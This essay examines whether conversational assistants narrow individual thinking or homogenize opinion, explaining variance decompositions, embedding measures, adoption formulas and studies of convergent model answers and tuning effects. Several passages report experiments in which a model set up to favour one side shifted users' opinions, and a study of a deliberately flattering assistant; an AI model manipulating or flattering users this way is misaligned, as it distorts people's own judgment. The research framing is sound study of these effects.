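# Do conversational assistants narrow individual thinking or flatten opinion across a population?

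## What does it mean for one person's thinking to narrow, or for a population's to converge?

A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and writes text on request in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that a company first trains on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, a step called preference tuning, so that it gives the kind of answer raters favour.

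Many people now use a small number of these products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a Japanese-language recap of its September developer conference, reports 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Google's August announcement, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), marks an increase from the 750 million monthly users that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Such company counts are probably too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI researchers have described a method that counts login credentials and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts can be counted twice. Polls avoid this double counting. When Epoch AI, a research group, polled registered voters at a time when both apps still had hundreds of millions of users, about 35% said they had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% said they had used Gemini.

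What people do with assistants matters as much as how many use them. Tech Digest reported that OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations for a 2025 working paper. They found that 77% of use was looking for information, asking for practical guidance or writing. Through these activities, people learn what views there are on a subject and put their own into words. Friends, teachers and newspapers also influence both, but they vary from person to person. If a billion people put their questions to two or three models that give similar answers, a source of variety could be lost.

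One person might come to consider fewer possibilities than before, or people might come to differ less from one another. These are different losses. A student who used to weigh four readings of a novel and now weighs one has narrowed her thinking, even if all of her classmates picked different readings. If all thirty students in a class come to weigh the same four readings, their thinking has converged, though individual students may not notice any loss.

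### Two kinds of diversity

Narrowing is a fall in within-person diversity, the range of ideas, arguments or positions that one person considers or produces. Homogenization is a fall in between-person diversity, which is how much people differ from one another on the same question or task. Convergence means, more specifically, that people who started apart end closer together. An experiment that compares assistant users with a separate group working alone can show homogenization without tracking whether the same people became more alike over time.

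The economist Tyler Cowen drew the same distinction for whole societies in *The Fate of Culture*, an essay on globalization. When one country imports another's art, its inhabitants have more to choose from, but the two countries become more alike. For example, Mexicans can drink frappuccinos and Americans can eat burritos. Cowen argued that variety within countries and variety between them often move in opposite directions, and that critics who looked only at differences between countries overlooked the variety within them.

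Statistics has an exact version of this split, the law of total variance. Variance is a measure of spread: take each value's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. If every person in a group considers several positions on a numerical scale, then

total variance = average variance within persons + variance of the persons' averages

or, in symbols,

Var(X) = E[Var(X | P)] + Var(E[X | P])

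Here X is a position picked at random from all those under consideration, P is the person considering it, and E is the average. The within part and the between part add up to the total, so any change in the total must come from one or both of them.

Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding how much they support a plan to close their town's main street to cars, on a scale from 0 (entirely against) to 10 (entirely for). Ana considers positions 2 and 4, and Ben considers 6 and 8. Ana's average is 3 and each of her positions is 1 away from it, so her variance is 1. Ben's average is 7 and his variance is also 1, so the within part is 1. The two averages are each 2 away from the overall average of 5, so the between part is 4 and the total is 5. The table compares this starting point with three possible changes.

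| Outcome | Ana considers | Ben considers | Within part | Between part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss (the start) | 2 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Narrowing only | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Homogenization only | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both losses | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana and Ben only have an assistant correct the spelling in their letters to the council, they go on thinking what they thought before, so their thinking neither narrows nor converges. If each asks for help making the case they already lean towards, each may get a good case and stop there. Their thinking has then narrowed without converging, because they disagree as much as ever but neither is considering another position.

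Homogenization without narrowing looks more like good practice. Ana and Ben each ask for the strongest arguments on both sides, get the same two arguments, and come away giving equal weight to 2 and 8. Each now considers a much wider range than before, but they are both weighing the same positions. Narrowing and homogenization occur together if each just asks what the town should do and accepts the same compromise, such as a weekend closure.

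In the homogenization-only case, the total rises from 5 to 9 while the difference between the two people disappears. A researcher who pooled the positions and measured only their overall spread would report that diversity had grown.

The group's average stays at 5 throughout the table, but an assistant could also change it. If a persuasive assistant moved every starting position up by 2 points, Ana would weigh positions 4 and 6, Ben would weigh 8 and 10, and the average would rise to 7. Both parts of the variance would stay the same. A change in a group's average opinion is called a mean shift, and it doesn't by itself show how spread out the group's opinions are.

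Another limitation is that the between part compares only people's averages. If Ana settled firmly on 5 while Ben wavered between 0 and 10, the between part would be 0, though hardly anyone would say that the two thought alike. Also, most of what people write has no position on a scale, so researchers first have to turn texts into something they can compare.

The same split applies to ideas that can't be placed on a scale. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) divide the diversity of a collection of product ideas into diversity between "ideators" and diversity within them, with a different cause for each. People's ideas differ from one another's because each person knows a small and idiosyncratic part of the world. Asked for fitness products, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migration routes, and a sedentary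 software engineer an app that turns workouts into a game. Within one person's ideas, diversity is limited by the tendency to get stuck on early ones, which psychologists call fixation.

Deng and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models. Giving each session the persona of a different ordinary person, such as a "Zumba-loving college student", increased diversity across sessions but made each session more fixated, reducing the diversity within it. A second instruction, to draft short titles and make them different from one another before writing out the ideas, reduced the fixation. Together, the two instructions produced more diversity than the human participants had. Because the ideas came from model sessions, the experiment leaves open how using a model affects a person's thinking.

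### Wording, ideas and beliefs

People can differ in the words they use, the ideas those words express, and what they believe, and any of these can change without the others.

A set of texts can vary widely in its words (lexical diversity) without varying much in its ideas (conceptual diversity), or the reverse. Researchers often compare texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with a similarity score near 1 for texts that are nearly the same. Deng and colleagues found two people who had both suggested eating more fruit, one adding vegetables and the other naming apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. Their suggestions scored only 0.37. Two suggestions from a model, one for a smart kettlebell and one for a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. The pair with nearly the same idea scored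 lower than the pair with different products. A study that finds a fall in lexical diversity therefore does not necessarily show a fall in conceptual diversity. Deng and colleagues suspect that confusing the two led earlier comparisons to exaggerate how much less varied models are than people.

A person can also come up with a wide range of ideas without changing her beliefs. A debater, for example, can produce ten arguments for a tax she opposes and still oppose it.

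*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenization as "reduced diversity across users' outputs", and lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as places where it may appear. This definition is clear, but it covers only what people produce. If Ana and Ben both send the council a letter that the same assistant drafted, the two letters may match almost line for line while Ana remains at 3 and Ben at 7. Similar texts therefore do not prove that the people who submit them think alike. People who agree completely can also write in very different styles, so varied texts do not prove that opinions differ.

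When a language model polishes Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays that people have already written, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it becomes harder to predict a writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites this as evidence of lost diversity. The language does become less diverse, and readers can learn less about the writers from it, but having their sentences polished does not change the writers' politics.

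What people write can nevertheless affect what they believe. Sourati and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers had participants write about social media with a model set up to favour one side. The participants tended to take the model's side in their writing, and their own opinions shifted in a survey afterwards. Only the survey measured belief, and without it the experiments would have supported the much weaker finding that people accept suggestions while they write.

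One person's output may also affect another person's thinking. Zhivar Sourati told the University of Southern California's news service that people who do not use assistants would feel pressure to match those around them who do, because the common way of talking would seem more credible (Grimmett, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*). This prediction is plausible but still needs testing. If it is correct, uniform output would matter even if users' own thinking stayed as varied as before.

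### The homogenization thesis

Sourati and colleagues give the main statement of the worry in an opinion piece published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. Drawing on research from linguistics, psychology and computer science, they argue that widespread use of the same few models may standardize human language, perspective and reasoning.

The argument starts with the models' training text, which overrepresents some groups, mainly English speakers and well-off people in rich countries. Training then favours frequent patterns over rare ones, and preference tuning further reduces variety in style. People take up the resulting phrases and framings in their own writing and reasoning. Some of that writing ends up in the training data for later models, and the cycle repeats.

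Sourati and colleagues also answer the objection that schools, books and search engines made people more alike long before assistants did. They reply that a reader has to absorb a framework from a book, fit it to what she already knows, and apply it herself, usually later, and that she makes it partly her own in the process. An assistant can deliver the finished reasoning, so a user may never do this work. This is a good reason to expect a difference, but the size of the difference depends on how often people adopt an answer whole and how often they argue with it or rewrite it.

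The article treats several kinds of narrowing as one, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to know which loss is occurring. It describes a narrower range of model output, a narrower range of perspectives that individuals draw from their own lives, and "standardized expressions and thoughts across users". The first concerns software, the second is narrowing as defined above, and the third is homogenization. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

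Researchers studying models' opinions gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, questionnaires on values and morals 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than those of people from a range of cultures. This result describes the answers users might receive from one model, not the opinions of a thousand people. The similarity of those answers affects how much users differ only if they rely on them.

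In the creativity experiments that the article cites, participants who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more similar from one participant to the next. That similarity is homogenization of output. Having more ideas, in more detail, is no sign that each person's thinking narrowed, but it doesn't rule that out, since ten ideas can all be variations on one. The article treats both findings as part of a single decline in the diversity of reasoning.

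In the social media experiments, some participants wrote with a model that favoured social media and others with a model that opposed it. Each group's average opinion moved towards its model's position. A group's average can shift without its members' opinions becoming more alike, and a population divided between two such models could end up further apart than it began.

An earlier draft, the preprint *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), likens reliance on a few commercial models to an echo chamber. The comparison fits narrowing better than homogenization. People in an echo chamber hear mostly agreement, so each considers a narrow range of views, but people in different chambers can still disagree widely. If everyone used one assistant with one outlook, the differences between groups would disappear too.

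None of this refutes the thesis, which the researchers state fairly carefully. They write mostly about risks, accept that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate, and note the lack of studies that follow users over time. The university's summary is bolder and attributes to them the claim that cognitive diversity "is shrinking worldwide".

Confusing the individual and population levels makes it harder to choose a remedy. Sourati and colleagues want developers to build more human diversity into the models. Suppose a company did so by having its assistant give every user the same five well-chosen perspectives on each question. Each user might consider more perspectives than before, but they would all consider the same five. An assistant that gave each user one perspective, chosen at random from a large stock, would keep users different from one another but leave each with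 very little to consider.

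## How can each effect be measured?

Most studies of essays, stories and ideas measure diversity with embeddings. Researchers run every text through an embedding model, compute the distance between each pair, and average the distances.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three essays have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Researchers usually measure similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each of these embeddings is a vector of length 1, so the cosine can be calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The first two essays score 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, the first and third score 0, and the second and third score 0.6. Distance is one minus similarity, so the three distances are 0.2, 1 and 0.4, and their average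 is about 0.53.

If three people wrote the essays on the same topic, 0.53 is a between-person figure. If one person wrote all the texts, it is a within-person figure. Those texts could be her ideas for a product, the sentences of a single essay, or her requests in separate chat sessions. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the pairs of texts are chosen differently.

Liu and Shu (2026) note in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that, for embeddings of length 1, the average cosine equals one minus half the average squared distance. The average distance between texts in the example is therefore a variance, and it can be split into a within part and a between part, just as the variance of positions on a scale can.

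That split is easy to get wrong when each person contributes several ideas. In the earlier example, Ana first weighed positions 2 and 4 while Ben weighed 6 and 8, and later they both weighed 2 and 8. Half the average squared difference between Ana's positions and Ben's, taken over every pairing, is 9 both times, even though they ended up weighing the same positions. This is because the variety within each of them grew by as much as the difference between them shrank. Subtracting the variety within each person (1 at first, 9 later) leaves 8 and then 0, which shows the convergence. A researcher who has only one essay from each person can't make this correction.

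Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, collected enough ideas per person to measure similarity both within each person's ideas and across the group. Each participant used ChatGPT for some brainstorming tasks and, for others, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". The researchers compared each idea's embedding with the average for all participants' ideas on that task to measure similarity across the group, and with the average for the same person's ideas to measure similarity within that person's work.

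Researchers also have to decide what to embed. An embedding of a whole essay mixes its argument with its tone and format. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* instead used a language model to extract three to five key points from each essay, such as separate claims or story elements, and compared those. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) embeds keywords. It also describes a method that doesn't use distances between embeddings, in which a model trained to detect whether one statement follows from another can estimate how many different propositions a set of texts contains.

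### Adding more essays

*Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Creative Diversity* (Moon, Green and Kushlev, 2025) introduced the diversity growth rate, which measures how much new material each additional essay adds to a pool. An average distance does not show this. If every applicant to a college writes about learning resilience from a sports injury, the tenth essay adds almost nothing, whereas essays about different experiences keep adding new material.

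*Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content* (Moon, Kronthal and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the analysis, shows one way to compute such a rate. The researchers scored single essays for how widely they ranged in meaning, then drew random pools of 2 to 34 essays and scored each pool as if it were one text. They subtracted the average score of a single essay from each pool's score, then fitted a line relating this gain to the logarithm of the number of essays. The growth rate is the slope of that line.

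The slope was 0.59 for human-written application essays and 0.04 for GPT-4's. Because the scale is logarithmic, each doubling of the pool adds the same amount, about 0.41 points for the human essays and 0.03 for GPT-4's. On the fitted lines, a pool of 34 human essays scores about 5.1 points above a single one, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4.

Subtracting the single-essay score is useful because it separates the variety within an essay from the variety that other authors add. But the comparison is between people and a model, so it shows only what would happen to the pool if applicants submitted GPT-4's essays unchanged, and many would edit them.

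### Adding more users

Experiments usually compare a group in which everyone has an assistant with a group in which nobody does. In real populations, only some people have one. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for these mixed populations.

Let x be the share of people who use the assistant, and pick two people at random. The chance that neither uses it is (1 − x)², and the chance that both do is x². The chance that one does and the other doesn't is 2x(1 − x), because either of them could be the user. Diversity is the average distance between two randomly chosen people's work, so each kind of pair counts in proportion to how often it turns up:

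D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(without) + x² × D(with) + 2x(1 − x) × D(across)

D(without) is the average distance between the work of two non-users, D(with) is the average for two users, and D(across) is the average for a user and a non-user. If the researcher scores two pieces of work as 0 apart when they contain the same idea and 1 apart when they don't, each D is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of that type had different ideas.

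If the three distances are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.70, users' work is half as varied as non-users' work and also differs a good deal from it.

| Share using the assistant | Two non-users | Two users | One of each | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.384 | 0.012 | 0.224 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.216 | 0.048 | 0.336 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.192 | 0.224 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.30 |

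When a fifth of people use the assistant, diversity rises slightly, to 0.62, because these users bring in material that nobody else has, even though they resemble one another. The gain is gone when 40% of people use the assistant, and when everyone uses it, diversity is half its starting level.

With these numbers the formula simplifies to 0.60 + 0.2x − 0.5x², which peaks at x = 0.2. In general, diversity rises at first only if D(across) is larger than D(without), meaning that an early user's work differs more from a non-user's than two non-users' work differs from each other's. If D(across) were 0.55 in the example, diversity would fall from the first user on. A pilot study that gives an assistant to a small share of a population could thus find more diversity, but that would be little evidence of what happens when everybody has it.

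The formula is exact for a mixture of two fixed groups, but a real population may not behave like one. Nguyen and colleagues collected work under controlled conditions and simulated adoption by mixing the samples, and several of the resulting curves peaked at partial adoption. In real life, people choose whether to use an assistant, and those who do may already have been unusual. Non-users may also start to imitate users, as Sourati predicted, which would change D(without) and D(across) as x grows.

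### What can distort a text measure

The average similarity between texts can change without any change in ideas. Liu reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit political forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed far less. Liu and Shu later tested whether comment length explained this finding. The same set of comments had an average similarity of 0.904 when cut to 10 words and 0.968 when cut to 150, a difference eight times as large as the original effect. Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of author, date or topic, reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they compared comments only with others of similar length, no reliable difference remained.

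This is a serious problem for studies that follow a website over time, because the length of posts keeps changing. Experiments are also at risk if the assistant makes people write more. Comparing only texts of similar length is a simple precaution. Changing the embedding model can also help, but of the two replacements Liu and Shu tried, one was hardly affected by length and the other was affected even more than the original.

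The choice of embedding model also determines what kind of diversity a study measures. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the average distances were nearly equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the language models. With an embedding model for style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the language models. Reporting only one of these results could have been misleading. Raw values can't be compared across embedding models either. Random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 under one of Liu and Shu's models and 0.11 under another.

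Even with a good embedding model, the average distance between people's ideas doesn't show how many different ideas there are. If half the people in a town have one idea, the other half have another, and the two ideas are 1 apart, then two random residents are on average about 0.5 apart. The average is also about 0.5 in a town where everybody has a different idea and any two ideas are 0.5 apart.

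*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates how many kinds of text a collection contains, how evenly the texts are spread among them, and how different the kinds are. A single average can blur these three properties. The researchers built collections of Wikipedia sentences that varied in one property at a time, and tested whether 21 measures put the collections in the right order. Average pairwise distance, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using it.

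That advice may be too strong for research on homogenization. The test used collections of 10,000 sentences, whereas experiments on people usually have a few hundred essays or lists of ideas. The adoption formula and the split between the two levels also depend on average distance. A sensible compromise is to keep average distance and report a count of distinct ideas beside it.

Variety of ideas has to be measured separately from variety of words. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found that the variety of words in college applications rose after ChatGPT's release while the variety of ideas fell. When researchers count words, the results also depend on the length of the phrases counted. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) counted repeated runs of one to five words, because two sets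 of essays can use single words about equally often while one of them repeats many more five-word phrases. They also matched key points between essays, and every group's diversity score changed with how similar two points had to be to count as the same.

A shared task also makes texts look alike. Everyone who answers "Write a metaphor about time" will mention time, and will probably write a sentence or two. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, based partly on the finding that answers to the same request were much more similar than answers to unrelated ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still had a similarity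 above 0.8, their main threshold for convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request explains part of the similarity but not all of it.

The best baseline is a group of people who do the same task without help. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, divide the diversity of a model's answers by the diversity of unaided people's answers, where diversity is one minus average similarity. If average similarity is 0.80 for the model and 0.70 for people, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. What they compare depends on the task: plot summaries for stories, wording for slogans, and the underlying use for ideas about new ways to use an object.

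### Opinions

A study can measure opinions on a scale without embeddings. It can track at least three outcomes: the average, the variance, and the gap between people who first leaned opposite ways. Suppose four other residents of Ana and Ben's town each settle on one position about closing the main street. Carla and Dev lean against closing it, and Emma and Farid lean towards it.

| Outcome | Carla | Dev | Emma | Farid | Average | Variance | Gap between sides |
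|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean shift | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Everyone moves towards the middle | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Some people change sides | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, an assistant has shifted everyone's opinion by one point, which again leaves the variance unchanged. In the third row, the average is unchanged, but the variance has fallen by three quarters. A study that reported only average persuasion would find an effect in the second row and miss the loss of diversity in the third.

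The last row shows why the gap needs its own measure. Dev is now strongly in favour and Emma is mildly against, so the two original sides have the same average. But the positions in the town are still 2, 4, 6 and 8, so there is no less disagreement overall.

To measure this gap, researchers must record where people lean before they consult an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this for 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with a more flattering one. The main outcome was the difference between the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways, and the ordinary assistant narrowed it. The group without a chat is essential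 because people may moderate or harden their views just by thinking for longer.

The limits of a rating scale can produce false convergence. Suppose four people at 4, 6, 8 and 10 all become more favourable by 2 points, but the scale stops at 10. The recorded positions become 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the variance falls from 5 to 2.75. The researcher would see homogenization, although there was only a mean shift that the scale was too short to record in full. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for such ceiling effects and found that they did not explain their result. Using questions on which few people hold extreme positions at the start reduces the risk.

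### One person's range

How widely one person thinks is harder to measure, because she never writes down most of the possibilities she considers. The simplest approach is to ask her for every argument she can think of on each side of a question and count the distinct ones. Each side needs its own count, because someone who gives six arguments for a tax and one against has the same total as someone who gives four and three, but a narrower view of the dispute. The counts also depend on patience, typing speed and willingness to please the researcher. And a person who can list opposing arguments on request may never think of them when making a decision.

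Someone also has to decide when two arguments count as distinct. In Anderson and colleagues' brainstorming study, raters who did not know which tool each idea came from sorted 1,271 ideas into 181 categories. Participants covered more categories with ChatGPT than with the cards, but the average distance among a person's own ideas showed no clear difference. The two measures can give different results because additional ideas often fall into new categories without being any farther from the person's other ideas. People who produce more ideas also have more chances to reach a new category, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of ideas.

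A computer can do the sorting for much larger collections. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers separated what users asked for from how they phrased it, and counted a phrasing as new if it differed by more than a set distance from all of that user's earlier ones. They also shuffled the order of each user's sessions to check that any decline in new phrasings over time was real. Users soon settled into two to four phrasings each, but different users did not grow more alike. This is a clear case of narrowing without homogenization, but it concerns how people phrase their requests, and the same users kept bringing the assistant new tasks.

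Another approach is to count the hypotheses a person tries. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, participants learn that 2, 4, 6 follows a rule and propose other triples to find out what it is. Many people think of "even numbers going up by two", test only triples that fit, and never discover that any increasing numbers will do. Researchers can see the search in this puzzle, which they cannot do with a finished essay. But a low count can mean either a narrow search or an efficient one, because a person who finds the correct answer quickly will have tried few hypotheses. It is also uncertain how well behaviour in a number puzzle predicts how people think about politics or medicine.

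Psychologists score longer texts for integrative complexity, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Trained readers give a low score to a passage that recognizes only one side of an issue, a middling score to one that recognizes several sides, and a high score to one that also explains how they relate. This comes closer to measuring the quality of someone's reasoning than a count does. However, a passage can score high by connecting just two perspectives, and a simple conclusion may follow long and varied thought. An assistant can also write a balanced, well-connected paragraph for someone who hasn't thought about the issue, so the score reflects a person's own thinking only when she writes without help.

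Creativity researchers also often score ideas by rarity, or how few other people had them. Rarity doesn't measure the range of a person's ideas, because ten versions of one very unusual idea would score highly even though their author had explored only one possibility.

### A study of both levels

To measure narrowing and homogenization together, a study would need to give many people several tasks each, randomly assign only some of them an assistant, and later test everyone without one. Suppose 600 people each state a position on several public questions and list arguments on both sides before getting any help. The researchers then randomly give half of them the same assistant and ask everyone to write about the questions and brainstorm on some practical problems. A few weeks later, all 600 work alone on some of the old questions and some new ones.

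Researchers need to give each person several tasks because people vary from day to day and topic to topic. If Ana and Ben each write a single essay, part of the distance between their essays would also appear between two essays by Ana. With repeated tasks, researchers can estimate and remove that part. They can also tell whether someone who lists few arguments on one question has a narrow range in general or just doesn't know the subject.

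Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups were equally varied at the start, and researchers can check this using the recorded positions. The unaided group shows how much similarity comes from the tasks. A third group, using various assistants, would help show whether any convergence comes from sharing one assistant or from having help at all.

For each task, the researchers would compute the average distance between people in the same group and, for each person, the average distance between their own ideas. Text length and the number of ideas should be equal in these comparisons. The 300 people in each group form 44,850 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one unusual participant affects 299 of them. The uncertainty in the result therefore depends mainly on the number of people.

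Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment already has much of this design, with random assignment, a group without a chat, recorded leanings and ten decisions per person. But each decision came straight after the chat, so the experiment lacks the later test that separates people's thinking from the help they had. If users' essays were alike while they had the assistant, but a few weeks later differed from one another as much as the unaided group's did, then the assistant changed what they wrote but probably not how they think. If they still gave the same few arguments on the old questions, they had kept what the assistant told them. If they also gave a smaller range of arguments on the new questions, that would be evidence that their own thinking had narrowed.

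## Do assistants give different people the same answers?

The simplest way assistants could make people more alike is by giving everyone who asks a question much the same answer. Researchers measure how often this happens by sending language models the same request many times and comparing the replies.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 requests with no single right answer from real conversations in WildChat. It tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, and each model answered each request 50 times. One request was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and another was for a short description of a range of phone cases.

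Individual models often repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both described the phone cases using the words "with bold, eye-catching". Someone who switches assistants to find a fresh idea may therefore get a similar one.

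Schaeffer and colleagues showed that part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. They also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. In Jiang and colleagues' plot, the answers form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comparisons in answers from 43 of the original models, they found that 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest were spread across dozens of other comparisons. Time also drew less varied answers than most of the eleven other subjects they tried, such as love and food, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing similarity.

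Neither analysis shows whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly might just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human answers online, but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the first, respondents list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In the second, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. In the third, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, so that several versions of one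 product couldn't inflate the similarity. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers.

| Test | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were individually about as original as people's, so a user who sees only her own conversation would have no reason to suspect that others are getting similar answers.

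The models at first listed longer uses than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the request until the lengths were closer. They also compared one-word uses alone, and the distances were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. That gap is half the original, which suggests that the form of the answers explains some of the difference.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches, so it didn't need embeddings. It gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

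For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples in a survey around 2004. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students began with oak. The tasks differed, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but a broader group of people would probably have varied even more. The one clear exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

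### Why the answers are alike

Models from different companies learn from much the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, and to developers' similar designs and training methods. If the pages often compare time to a river, a model trained to predict the next word will learn to give "river" a high probability in that comparison, whichever company trains it. Some of the shared text may also come from other models.

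However, word frequency alone doesn't explain which answer the models favour. Potato is a more common word than carrot, but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables in Parikh's study. The models' favourite had the highest word frequency of all their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. The models may be learning which example people treat as typical.

Shared training data also can't explain why a model's answers would vary less than the data itself. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, define generative monoculture as exactly this loss:

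Dispersion(h(x) | x from the model) < Dispersion(h(x) | x from the source data)

Here x is a text, h(x) is a feature of it, such as how positive it is, and dispersion measures spread. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers used human texts that the models had probably learned from. They took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books, had models review the same books, and scored the reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

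The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning), followed by preference tuning.

| Who wrote the reviews | Share of books with an average score above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before either kind of tuning | 5.9% |
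| Vicuna, based on Llama 2, with instruction tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, with preference tuning | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The tuned models gave almost nothing but praise to books that had divided human readers. A student who relied on GPT-4 for opinions of a controversial novel might never encounter criticism of it. But less variety can also be an improvement. When Wu and colleagues compared solutions to programming problems, the models used a narrower range of algorithms than people did, but the models' solutions ran faster and were more than twice as likely to be correct.

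Wu and colleagues blame preference tuning for most of the lost variety. Their comparison can't isolate its effect, because different developers tuned Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different data. Researchers have since compared successive versions of the same model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that answers were already very similar after instruction tuning and that preference tuning added only a little. Parikh found the same pattern in OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions. The share of its answers that matched the 105 models' favourites rose from 23% to 54% with instruction tuning, then to 58% with preference tuning.

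Instruction tuning seems mainly to reinforce answers that a model already tends to give. Fortier and colleagues added one example, which compared time to a sandwich, to a training set of about a thousand. The tuned model never used the sandwich metaphor, and 48% of its metaphors for time were still about rivers. Adding one example of a comparison that was already common in the model's output made that comparison more common. The model picked up the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times.

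Preference tuning can add to the effect by favouring one of several equally good answers. Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Suppose half of all users prefer the river metaphor and half prefer one about a thief. If the reward model scores the river even slightly higher, training pushes the assistant towards the river for everyone.

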